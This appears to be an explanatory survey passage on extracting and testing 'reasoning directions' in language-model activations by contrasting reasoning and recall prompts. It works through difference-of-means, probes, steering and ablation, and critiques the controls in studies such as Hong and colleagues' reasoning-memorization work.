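# Reasoning directions in transformer activations: finding candidates by contrasting prompts, and what the contrast misses

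## What a direction is and how a contrast produces one

A reasoning direction is a direction in a large language model's activation space along which reasoning and non-reasoning inputs differ. Interpretability researchers look for one by running the model on two sets of inputs, one labelled as reasoning and one not, and comparing the model's average activations on each. If a model depended on such a direction, an observer could use it to tell when the model was reasoning, and could perhaps make the model reason more by shifting its activations in that direction.

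Researchers used this technique for other purposes before applying it to reasoning. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the difference between a model's internal states on one pair of prompts and added it back while the model generated text. In one example, the model then wrote about weddings regardless of what the user had asked. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applied the same subtraction to true and false statements.

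### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. The models at issue here are transformers. A transformer first turns every token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes new values at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector already there. If h⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector at some token position after layer l, and a⁽ˡ⁾ and m⁽ˡ⁾ are the outputs of attention and MLP, then

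h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless another layer cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the activation into a score for every possible next token. The number of entries in the activation vector, d, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

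Because each layer adds its output to the stream, an experimenter can add a vector too, and later layers will process it with the rest of the sum. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior, so the individual coordinates of an activation have no special status. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors that may point anywhere in the d-dimensional space, and measure an activation's value along a direction by the dot product of the two.

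Treating a direction as meaningful relies on an empirical assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers now usually state it as the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space, where a feature is any property of the input or of the computation that the model represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's appeal to early word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". This pattern was inconsistent, and one set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. The strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all features, fails because some features need more than one dimension. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two. The weak version covers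 only some features and is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

Lee and colleagues would replace both with a claim about one feature, in one model, at one location, on one set of inputs. Their best argument for this is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that predicted from its activations whether a square held a white or a black stone were 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers instead had them predict whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model had represented the board linearly all along, but the researchers had first described the stones in different terms than the model used. "Reasoning" is also a researcher's description, and a model may not sort its inputs by it.

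### From two sets of inputs to a direction

The commonest way to get a direction is the difference of means. Take a set R of reasoning inputs and a set N of other inputs, record one activation h(x) for each input x at a fixed layer, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (1/|R|) Σ h(x) over x in R − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over x in N

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compute r this way from questions like "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" and questions like what the capital of the USA is. Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets have equally, but r keeps every other average difference between them, including those the researcher never intended.

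Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = r/‖r‖. The projection score r̂ᵀh measures how far an activation h lies along this direction. Steering replaces h with h + αr while the model runs, where α sets the strength and sign. Ablation replaces h with h − r̂r̂ᵀh, which removes only the component of h along r̂.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose a model produces the activations (2, 4) and (8, 4) on two reasoning questions and (−1, 0) and (5, 0) on two recall questions. The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

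| Activation | Set | Projection score | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | reasoning | 4.4 | (−0.64, 0.48) |
| (8, 4) | reasoning | 8.0 | (3.2, −2.4) |
| (−1, 0) | recall | −0.6 | (−0.64, 0.48) |
| (5, 0) | recall | 3.0 | (3.2, −2.4) |

Both reasoning questions score above both recall questions. A new activation, (2, 1), has a score of 2.0. Steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), where it scores 7.0, and ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6), where it scores 0. In the last column of the table, each reasoning point coincides with a recall point after ablation, so no classifier could tell the two sets apart. The match is never this complete with real data, but ablating r̂ always makes the averages of the two sets equal at that layer, because the difference between them was r. Ablation also lowers the recall questions' average score from 1.2 to 0, so zero is not a neutral value here.

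Coefficients from different papers are often not comparable. Hong and colleagues multiply α by the full vector r, while others multiply it by r̂. In the example, α = 1 means a push of 5 units under the first convention and 1 unit under the second. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, find both conventions in Arditi and colleagues' well-known study of how models refuse harmful requests. That study added the vector at its full length, so the length mattered, but normalised it before removing it, so only the line it lay on mattered. Raising α too far also breaks the output. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, raised α until this happened, and found that fluency had already dropped to about three quarters of its normal level at the strength where text steering worked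 best.

### Probes, AUROC and sparse autoencoders

The other common estimator is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations. A linear probe computes wᵀh + b, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to sort the training examples as well as possible. The normalised w is also a direction, often different from r̂. On separable data, logistic regression, the usual training method, converges to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. For the four points above, this boundary is a horizontal line because all the reasoning points have second coordinate 4 and all the recall points have 0. The probe's direction is therefore (0, 1), while the difference of means gives (0.6, 0.8).

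The four points don't determine which of these directions the model uses. The model may represent reasoning along (0.6, 0.8), with the horizontal spread coming from an unrelated property such as topic. In that case, the probe has tilted away from the true direction because this reduces interference from topic, which is Marks and Tegmark's criticism of logistic regression. Or the model may represent reasoning along (0, 1), and the reasoning questions happen to lie 3 units further along the topic axis. In that case, the probe is right and the difference of means has picked up topic. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of this second case, in which a direction computed from finite data absorbs other factors that co-occur with the label.

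Such interference is expected because models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features' directions have to overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) explains that even if a model stores "cat" and "happy" along directions that are not perpendicular, a probe can recover "cat" perfectly if the probe's vector is perpendicular to the "happy" direction. The vector that best reads a feature then differs from the vector that stores it. Marks and Tegmark relate the two with a formula. With unlimited data, and if activations in both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹r, where r is the difference between the class means.

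Researchers usually grade a probe or a projection score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, two reasoning questions and two recall questions form four reasoning-recall pairs. Projecting onto r̂ ranks all four pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 1. If the second recall question had scored 5.0 instead of 3.0, it would have ranked above the lower-scoring reasoning question, and the AUROC would be 0.75.

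A perfect score on the training examples is very weak evidence that a linear probe will generalize, because with more dimensions than examples, a probe can almost always separate any labelling, even a random one. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's chain of thought (the intermediate steps it writes before its answer) would mention a hint planted in the prompt. Training AUROC was 1.00 in every case. On held-out items from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, AUROC was 0.61 to 0.70 for the separate hints. Even these scores overstate the probes' performance, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same held-out items.

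A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces directions without any labels. It is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum h ≈ b + Σ xᵢWᵢ, where the Wᵢ are directions from a large learned dictionary and the xᵢ are the amounts of each. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once, so only a few xᵢ are nonzero for any activation. Each dictionary entry is a feature in the SAE sense, and some are easy to interpret. Early SAEs found one for words beginning with "w", and a later SAE found one in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers use the contrast afterwards, to pick out the entries that are more active on reasoning material.

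### The choices behind every search

Finding a reasoning direction requires five choices: what to contrast, which token position to record the activation at, which layer to record it after, which estimator to use, and which model to study. Published directions differ on all five, and directions with the same name may have little else in common.

Researchers use three main kinds of contrast. They can compare questions that need reasoning with questions that need only recall. They can keep the question the same and change the instruction, for example by adding or removing a request to think step by step. They can also compare parts of one output, such as the sentences in which a model checks its work and the sentences in which it does not. The ideal contrast is a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the concept being studied. Zeng and colleagues use 100 pairs per concept, such as "a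 person is happy" and "a person is sad", and average the differences within pairs, which is arithmetically the same as taking the difference of means. Because subject, length and grammar are the same on both sides of each pair, their effects cancel. It is hard to think of a minimal pair for reasoning, since a question that needs three steps of inference and a question that needs one remembered fact seldom differ by only one word.

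The choice of token position affects what the contrast picks up. Hong and colleagues record activations at the last token of the user's turn, just before the model begins its answer. Marks and Tegmark use the punctuation mark that ends a statement, because they found information about the whole statement there when they swapped activations between prompts. When they recorded one token earlier, the activations sometimes grouped by the statement's last word. For example, statements ending in "China" formed one cluster, whether they were true or false.

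The choice of layer and model can determine whether a search finds one truth direction or two. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark compared the direction that separates true from false statements about cities with the direction that does so for their negations. The two were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and aligned in later layers. For statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", true and false statements separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

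### How to read a cosine

Researchers compare two directions by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which for unit vectors is their dot product. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In the worked example, the probe and the difference of means have a cosine of 0.8.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for d = 1,024 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. Two directions in 1,024 dimensions with a cosine of 0.1 are therefore more alike than chance would predict, by more than three standard deviations, but they are still 84 degrees apart and far from being the same direction. The squared cosine gives the share of one unit vector's squared length that lies along the other: 1% for a cosine of 0.1, 25%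 for 0.5, and 64% for 0.8. A cosine near zero doesn't prove that a model has learned to keep two concepts separate, because random vectors give the same result. Lee and colleagues make this point about earlier work that had interpreted it that way.

The random baseline also makes a cosine look more meaningful than it is, since real activations do not spread evenly over all directions. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) compared the input vectors of tokens in a range of transformers and found that almost any two vectors were considerably similar, with strongly negative cosines practically absent. Two directions computed from the same model can share some of this structure. A fairer test is to split each contrast in half, compute a direction from each half, and check whether the cosine between different contrasts is close to the cosine between halves of the same contrast.

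Yao and colleagues raise a more basic problem with comparing directions by cosine. A difference of means is a displacement in activation space, while a probe is a rule for computing a number from a point in that space, and the two respond differently to a change of units. Doubling the first coordinate of every point in the example changes r to (6, 4) but leaves the probe at (0, 1). Both work as before, but their cosine falls from 0.80 to 0.55. The cosine comparison therefore assumes that the model's coordinates have the right scale and, between layers, that they mean the same thing in both. Nguyen and colleagues report a case where this may matter. In Gemma-3 12B, three of their four hint-specific vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, against 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. But one vector, from an early layer, changed behaviour on other datasets about as well as those datasets'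 own vectors did, even though it didn't point the same way.

### Reading, adding and removing

A direction can support three claims: that the label can be read from it, that adding it changes behaviour, and that removing it breaks behaviour. Papers on steering and probing often conflate them. The main distinction Lee and colleagues draw is between the formation of a representation and its use. A representation has formed when a property has become linearly readable in the activations, which is all a probe can show. It is used when later computation draws on it to produce the output.

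Marks and Tegmark showed that how well a direction classifies statements can be a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. They trained probes on statements about which country a city is in, then added each probe's direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while it judged false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model calls a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.58. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar for planted hints. Across the four hints on GPQA, how well a probe predicted that the model would mention a hint was unrelated to how much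 steering made the model mention it.

A vector can steer a behaviour without representing the property that the behaviour is about. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference of means between likely and unlikely text that contained no true or false statements. Adding this vector made the 13-billion-parameter model call false statements true with an effect of 0.70, almost as strong as the vector built from true and false statements about cities. They suspect it had this effect because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish statements. The same direction was a poor classifier of truth, and it did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will also change what a model writes, which is why the web note *Residual Stream & Directions* recommends matched random directions as a control.

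Removing a direction is the closest test of whether the model needs it, but a negative result is hard to interpret. In the worked example, ablating the probe's direction (0, 1) erases the second coordinate and leaves the first. Along the first coordinate, the reasoning questions still lie 3 units further out on average, and the AUROC is still 0.75. If the model's behaviour survived the ablation, it might be relying on that coordinate. A positive result also needs a check, because ablation can damage a model in general. If the model also handles ordinary text badly after the ablation, its wrong answers to reasoning questions are only weak evidence that it needs the direction for reasoning.

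A candidate direction is one that a contrast has produced but whose role in the model's computation nobody has yet established. If researchers have only read the direction from activations, it remains a candidate however high its AUROC. A direction is load-bearing on a stated set of inputs if removing it, or changing the activation along it within the range of values the model itself produces, changes the model's behavior on those inputs more than the same operation on a random direction would. The inputs must be stated because a direction that a model needs for multi-step arithmetic may have no effect when the model is asked for a capital city.

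## Reasoning questions against recall questions

The simplest contrast is between questions that a model has to work out and questions whose answers it only has to remember. Hong and colleagues used this contrast to search for a reasoning direction, and concluded that a single direction mediates the interplay between reasoning and memorization. They call the vector they found at each layer a linear reasoning feature. They hypothesize that activating this feature lets a model solve problems using rules that carry over to new cases, and that without it the model stays in a "memorization mode" and does badly on altered versions of problems it has seen before.

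The hypothesis is about how a model arrives at an answer, but the contrast sorts questions by whether they are meant to require reasoning or recall. A model may answer an arithmetic word problem by recall if the problem was in its training data. So a direction that separates the two sets of questions may reflect the kind of question, the way the model answers it, or both.

### The questions and their labels

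Hong and colleagues used five sets of questions. They put all of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, in the reasoning group, along with MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems that translators put into ten other languages. The recall group included PopQA, which asks for facts about named entities, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. The fifth set, MMLU-Pro, has more than 12,000 questions in 14 subjects from mathematics to law, most with ten answer options. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored its questions from 0 for pure recall to 1 for multi-step reasoning. Questions above 0.5 went into a reasoning part and the rest into a memory part.

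The instructions to GPT-4o define reasoning narrowly. They add 0.5 to the score if the question contains numbers or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for unit conversions, and they subtract 0.4 if the answer appears verbatim in science textbooks. A question with a number and one calculation step therefore scores 0.8. Inference from humanities knowledge counts as 0, the same as factual recall. In one worked example, a legal question about whether the owner of an apartment building must pay for a neighbor's injury gets 0.35, with the comment that it requires multi-step reasoning but still leans towards memorization. Within MMLU-Pro, the contrast is therefore close to one between questions with and without calculations.

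Three of the authors scored 100 of the questions, following the same instructions as GPT-4o. Their agreement with one another on the two-way split had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their average scores also ranked the questions much as GPT-4o's did, with a correlation of 0.851. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the scoring rules as a person would, but it isn't evidence that the rules pick out reasoning, because the human raters were applying the same rules.

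### How well the direction separates the questions

Hong and colleagues studied LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B. For each, they tested a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. They took the difference of means at each layer. Because they recorded the activations before the model began its answer, the direction cannot reflect any steps the model writes out later.

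They then plotted activations from a middle layer of each base model using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. In all four plots, a straight line separated the reasoning questions from the recall questions. The direction of greatest variation was also close to the difference of means, which is unsurprising because the difference between maths problems and trivia is likely to be the largest in the data. In all eight models, the cosine between activation and direction was mostly positive for reasoning questions and mostly negative for recall questions, most clearly in the middle layers. The base and instruction-tuned versions had very similar profiles across layers in every family except OLMo2. Hong and colleagues therefore suggest that models develop the direction during pretraining.

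They also tested whether the projection score tracks degrees of reasoning by comparing it with GPT-4o's score for each MMLU-Pro question. Spearman's ρ, the correlation between two rankings, was 0.840 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 in Mistral-7B, both base models. The reported p-values imply a sample of about 600 questions. They interpret the result as a spectrum, with questions near the middle needing both reasoning and memory.

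High correlations like these do not require a spectrum. Suppose a score sorts the questions perfectly into two equal halves, as GPT-4o's ratings do, but orders them at random within each half. With ranks running from 0 to 1, the average rank is 1/4 in the lower half and 3/4 in the upper half, so the covariance of the two rankings is

½(1/4)² + ½(3/4)² − (1/2)² = 1/16

Each ranking has a variance of 1/12, so ρ = (1/16)/(1/12) = 0.75. Mistral-7B's 0.752 is about what such a two-way sort would produce. LLaMA3-8B's 0.840 suggests some ordering within the halves too, though ties in GPT-4o's scores could account for part of the excess. The two rankings are also not independent, because GPT-4o's scores determined which MMLU-Pro questions went into which average. Hong and colleagues do not describe computing the correlation on questions left out of the averages.

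In their opening figure, Hong and colleagues describe values along the direction as correlating strongly with the model's ability to generalize. But they correlated those values with GPT-4o's score, which depends only on the text of the question and is the same for every model. The score therefore can't show whether LLaMA3-8B worked out a given answer or remembered it. Testing that would require checking whether the questions with low projection scores are the ones a model gets wrong when someone changes the numbers.

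The programming tasks in MBPP and HumanEval fell near the boundary in the LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B plots. Hong and colleagues see this as support for the spectrum, because programming takes both reasoning and recall. But programming tasks resemble neither word problems nor trivia, and inputs unrelated to a contrast can also score in the middle. We therefore can't tell from an intermediate score alone whether a task involves both abilities or is unrelated to the direction.

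### The case that the direction is not lexical

Hong and colleagues argue that their direction is not an effect of surface patterns such as wording, because it separates reasoning from recall across task formats, subjects and languages. This rules out some simple explanations. The direction cannot merely mark multiple choice, because both groups contain multiple-choice and open questions. It also cannot merely mark the language, because both groups contain English and Chinese (MGSM includes Chinese versions of its problems). Within MMLU-Pro, the format is constant, and questions from subjects as different as physics and history still fall on the side their scores predict.

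The argument does not apply to properties that differ between the groups in every format and language, such as whether a question requires calculation. GSM8K and MGSM consist of arithmetic problems, and the scoring rules put MMLU-Pro's numerical questions in the same group. MGSM's ten languages add less variety than one might expect, because its problems are translated from GSM8K. A direction for "this question contains quantities to combine" would separate all these sets in every language. The test is also easier because Hong and colleagues computed the direction from the same pooled datasets that it then separates. A stricter test would compute it from English MMLU-Pro questions alone and apply it to Chinese word problems and trivia. Length and vocabulary may matter too. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) controlled for both in a similar contrast and did not dispute that a single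 direction separates the groups.

When each kind of reasoning comes from its own dataset, a probe that separates the kinds perfectly may be detecting the dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive questions from three benchmarks, a different one for each kind. At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a linear probe on the last input token identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source dataset was necessarily just as accurate, because the two labels coincide. When Sahoo and colleagues removed from the activations whatever they could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format, but the result doesn't support this, because removing the dataset's identity also removes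 the label, whatever the model represents. The experiment does establish that the original 100% accuracy is not enough to determine whether the probe detected the kind of reasoning or the format. Hong and colleagues are in a better position because MMLU-Pro supplies questions to both of their groups.

### Steering towards reasoning or recall

The causal evidence comes from steering. Hong and colleagues added α times the difference of means to one layer's activations at every token of each question. They used positive α for the reasoning datasets and negative α for the recall datasets. They varied the size of α in steps of 0.05 and kept the value that scored best on validation questions. The models could generate up to 200 tokens per answer. The table gives the four base models' accuracy in percent on the test questions, before and after steering.

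| Dataset | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, memory part | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
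| C-Eval, humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and fell in none. The gains averaged 7.8 points on the two parts of MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that GPT-4o divided, and 2.0 points on the other four datasets. Some of the smaller gains may be noise. For example, Mistral-7B gained 1.1 points on GSM8K, but an accuracy of 35% on its 1,319 test problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

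A second experiment tests generalization more directly. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, made by changing the numbers and other details. Hong and colleagues varied α between −0.10 and 0.15, so each push was at most 15% of the distance between the two averages, and measured accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, GSM8K and the memory part of MMLU-Pro. As α rose above zero, all four models improved on both sets of maths problems. As it fell below zero, they improved on the memory questions and got worse at GSM-Symbolic. Their accuracy on GSM8K fell less, and even rose slightly at −0.05.

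Hong and colleagues infer that GSM8K problems were in the models' training data and that the models could answer them from memory, but not the new versions. If so, the direction affects the kind of reasoning that carries over to altered problems. Alternatively, if the altered problems are harder for the models, their correct answers may be easier to disrupt, and any change to the activations would then make more of them wrong. Adding a random vector of the same length on the same problems could distinguish the two explanations.

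### From steering to "mediated by a single direction"

In the main steering experiment, Hong and colleagues set the sign of α according to the dataset, which made the choice between reasoning and recall for the model. The table shows that, for most of these datasets, steering by some amount towards the average of their own group improves accuracy. The sweep on GSM-Symbolic is better evidence because it applies both signs to the same questions, and the maths and memory scores move in opposite directions. This makes it unlikely that the vector simply damages or improves performance in general. But we would expect the same pattern from a direction for calculation, which would help with word problems and interfere with a question about history.

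Tuning α on validation data is normal practice, and reporting accuracy on separate test questions protects the results from simple overfitting. But the unsteered model had no comparable tuning, and trying several strengths of an arbitrary vector and keeping the best one may also improve accuracy. Hong and colleagues describe how they tuned α in the appendix, but they report no random-vector control there or in the main text. The gains in the table therefore don't separate the effect of the direction itself from the benefit of choosing a helpful disturbance. Adding a vector could also raise a base model's score without improving its reasoning, for example by making it more likely to state an answer within 200 tokens.

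The 184 mislocated questions are weaker evidence than they seem. These are MMLU-Pro questions that GPT-4o's score and LLaMA3-8B's activation placed on opposite sides of the boundary between reasoning and recall. One question was how fast a sound wave of frequency 4f travels if a wave of frequency f travels at speed v. GPT-4o rated it a recall question, but the activation lay on the reasoning side, and LLaMA3-8B wrongly answered v/4. After Hong and colleagues pushed the activation towards recall, it correctly answered v. Accuracy over all 184 questions rose from 0 to 0.21.

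Accuracy started at 0 and could not fall, because Hong and colleagues had kept only questions that the model got wrong. A gain to 0.21 means about 39 correct answers. Guessing among ten options would produce about 18, and a model that knows something about the subject should do better than guessing on a second attempt. The same push may also have led the model to wrong answers on mislocated questions that it had answered correctly, but Hong and colleagues do not report results for those questions. Calling a question mislocated also assumes that the boundary lies at a projection score of zero, which the difference of means does not guarantee, as the worked example showed.

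Mediation also requires the direction to be necessary. Hong and colleagues give the formula for ablation but report no ablation results in the main text or the appendix. Steering with negative α can't replace ablation, because it shifts every activation by the same amount and leaves the differences between questions along the direction intact. Without an ablation result, we can't rule out that the model has other ways of doing whatever this direction does.

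The claim that there is a single direction needs separate evidence, because a difference of means always returns one vector per layer, however many directions distinguish the two sets. One test would be to ablate the direction and train a new probe on the remaining activations. If the probe could still tell reasoning questions from recall questions, other directions would also carry the distinction. Hong and colleagues refer to a set of linear features in some places and a single direction in others. By the definition in the previous section, their direction is a candidate with promising steering results, but not yet a load-bearing direction.

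*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small ablation experiment with a similar aim and a random control. It used 30 recall and 30 reasoning prompts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look for layers, attention heads and neurons specialized for one of the two tasks. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling the same number of random components lowered both by 2%. With 30 prompts of each kind, a drop of 14 or 15 points is only four or five questions. The experiment also disabled components rather than directions, so it gives little evidence about whether one direction would be enough.

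### What random vectors achieve elsewhere

Other steering experiments give some idea of how much the missing control could matter. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) added language-specific vectors while models worked on tasks in that language. On a test of multilingual inference, these vectors beat random ones by only 0.19 to 1.29 points. The paper attributes the small gap to the search over layers, strengths and positions, which can partly adapt even a random direction to the validation data. The gap was larger on MGSM, where the language vectors scored 65.87 and random vectors of the same length scored 62.43.

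How the steering strength is set can matter as much as the direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared a fixed strength with one that adapts to each input, using prompts that did not describe the task. With adaptive strength, a fitted direction raised GSM8K accuracy by 52 points and a random one raised it by 50. With fixed strength, the fitted direction raised accuracy by 18 points and the random one lowered it by 2. Hong and colleagues used one strength for all questions in a dataset, so the fixed-strength result on GSM8K is mildly in their favor. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the fitted direction raised accuracy by 36 points at fixed strength, but two kinds of random direction also raised it, by 8 and 18.5 points. Hong and colleagues' largest improvements are on MMLU-Pro, where a random control would have been most useful.

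Some reasoning vectors do pass the random-vector control. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) extracted a vector from a language model and added it to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both text and images. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 66.6% without steering, 66.4% with a random vector of the same length and 68.3% with the extracted vector, a gain of less than two points over either baseline.

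Other steering attempts have failed. Sahoo and colleagues also steered Qwen3-14B along the differences between their three kinds of reasoning. These directions scored 40.0% on their measure of recovered accuracy, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the 20 did at least as well as the real directions (p = 0.286). On medical multiple-choice questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that fixed difference-of-means steering did not improve accuracy, although the same method could shift whether the model refused a request. The paper's explanation is that a correct answer depends on many correct tokens in a row, which one constant push is unlikely to produce. Hong and colleagues' gains on MMLU-Pro conflict with this result, so whether steering can improve accuracy remains an open question, at least for short answers. Hong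 and colleagues leave longer chains of thought to future work.

### Building on the direction

If the direction does control reasoning, steering along it might replace some of the training that makes models better at reasoning. The blog post *Run-time Steering Can Surpass Post-Training* describes one person's attempt at this during a week at a 2025 alignment bootcamp. The author adapted Hong and colleagues' code, computed the difference between mean activations on reasoning and memorization questions, and added it to Llama-3.2-1B's activations while the model answered MMLU-Pro reasoning questions. The author compared the steered model with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained for reasoning.

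The base model steered at layer 6, the most effective layer, was more accurate than the instruction-tuned version and almost matched the reasoning model's 23%. Both are weak baselines, since guessing among ten options gives 10% and the author estimates that instruction tuning improved accuracy by only 3%. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow requests, which this benchmark barely measures, so a higher score does not make steering a replacement for instruction tuning. The post does not state the number of test questions, and picking the best layer by its accuracy favors the steered model. The author lists random vectors among the missing controls and writes that similar gains from them would count against the conclusion. The author is highly confident only that such directions exist for particular combinations of model and task, and has low confidence that the method generalizes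 broadly.

Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used the contrast to influence training. They extended the GPT-4o scoring to MATH, a set of competition problems, again splitting at 0.5, and computed a difference-of-means direction in the final layer of two small Qwen3 models. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers to each problem and receives a reward for correct ones. Their method, DiRL, sorts the answers by the sign of their average projection onto the direction. It adds reward for novelty to answers on the reasoning side and reduces the reward for answers on the memorization side that differ from the reasoning-side ones. On 500 MATH problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 64.6% under ordinary rewards, and the 4-billion-parameter model reached 83.0%, compared with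 77.4%.

Xia and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, including the division into two sides, and each removal lowered accuracy. They did not test a random direction, so dividing the answers along some other direction might help as much. They also report that, in the larger model, 60.0% of answers on a hard maths competition were reasoning answers with DiRL, compared with 45.8% with the strongest rival method. But they identified reasoning answers using the same direction that training had rewarded, so the higher share mainly confirms that the reward worked. They acknowledge that one global direction may not be enough for complex tasks, which could involve separate dimensions for planning, symbolic manipulation and factual recall.

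## Checking the recall contrast for length, wording and further training

Maths problems tend to be longer than trivia questions and to use different words, so a direction that separates the two groups may reflect either difference. Working with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 28 layers and 1,024-dimensional activations, Nabi measured how well length and wording alone can separate the groups. Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning, to find out whether the direction persists. This matters for methods such as DiRL, which computes a direction before training and relies on it until the end.

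### Three attempts at matching length

Nabi first compared MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, with PopQA. A classifier given only each prompt's length reached an AUROC of 0.994. The model's activations also separated the two sets, but this is not evidence about reasoning because the prompt lengths differ so much.

In the second attempt, Nabi paired each maths problem with a recall question of almost the same length. This left only 20 questions, too few to test a probe with 1,024 weights.

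For the third attempt, Nabi added GSM8K to the reasoning questions and TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, to the recall questions. Removing duplicates shrank the pool from 160,624 questions to 97,477. Nabi then sorted the questions into bins ten tokens wide and balanced the two groups across the bins, which left 200 reasoning and 200 recall questions. Length alone now separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.66. Part of that signal may come from length differences within the bins, where a 21-token question and a 29-token question count as equally long. Matching also favours short maths problems and long trivia questions, so the final 400 may not be typical of either group.

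The table gives the results on held-out questions. Nabi trained each classifier on four fifths of the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for all five splits. For the classifiers that use activations, the figures are from the best layer.

| Classifier | Layer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | – | 0.648 | 0.665 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | – | 0.960 | 0.991 |
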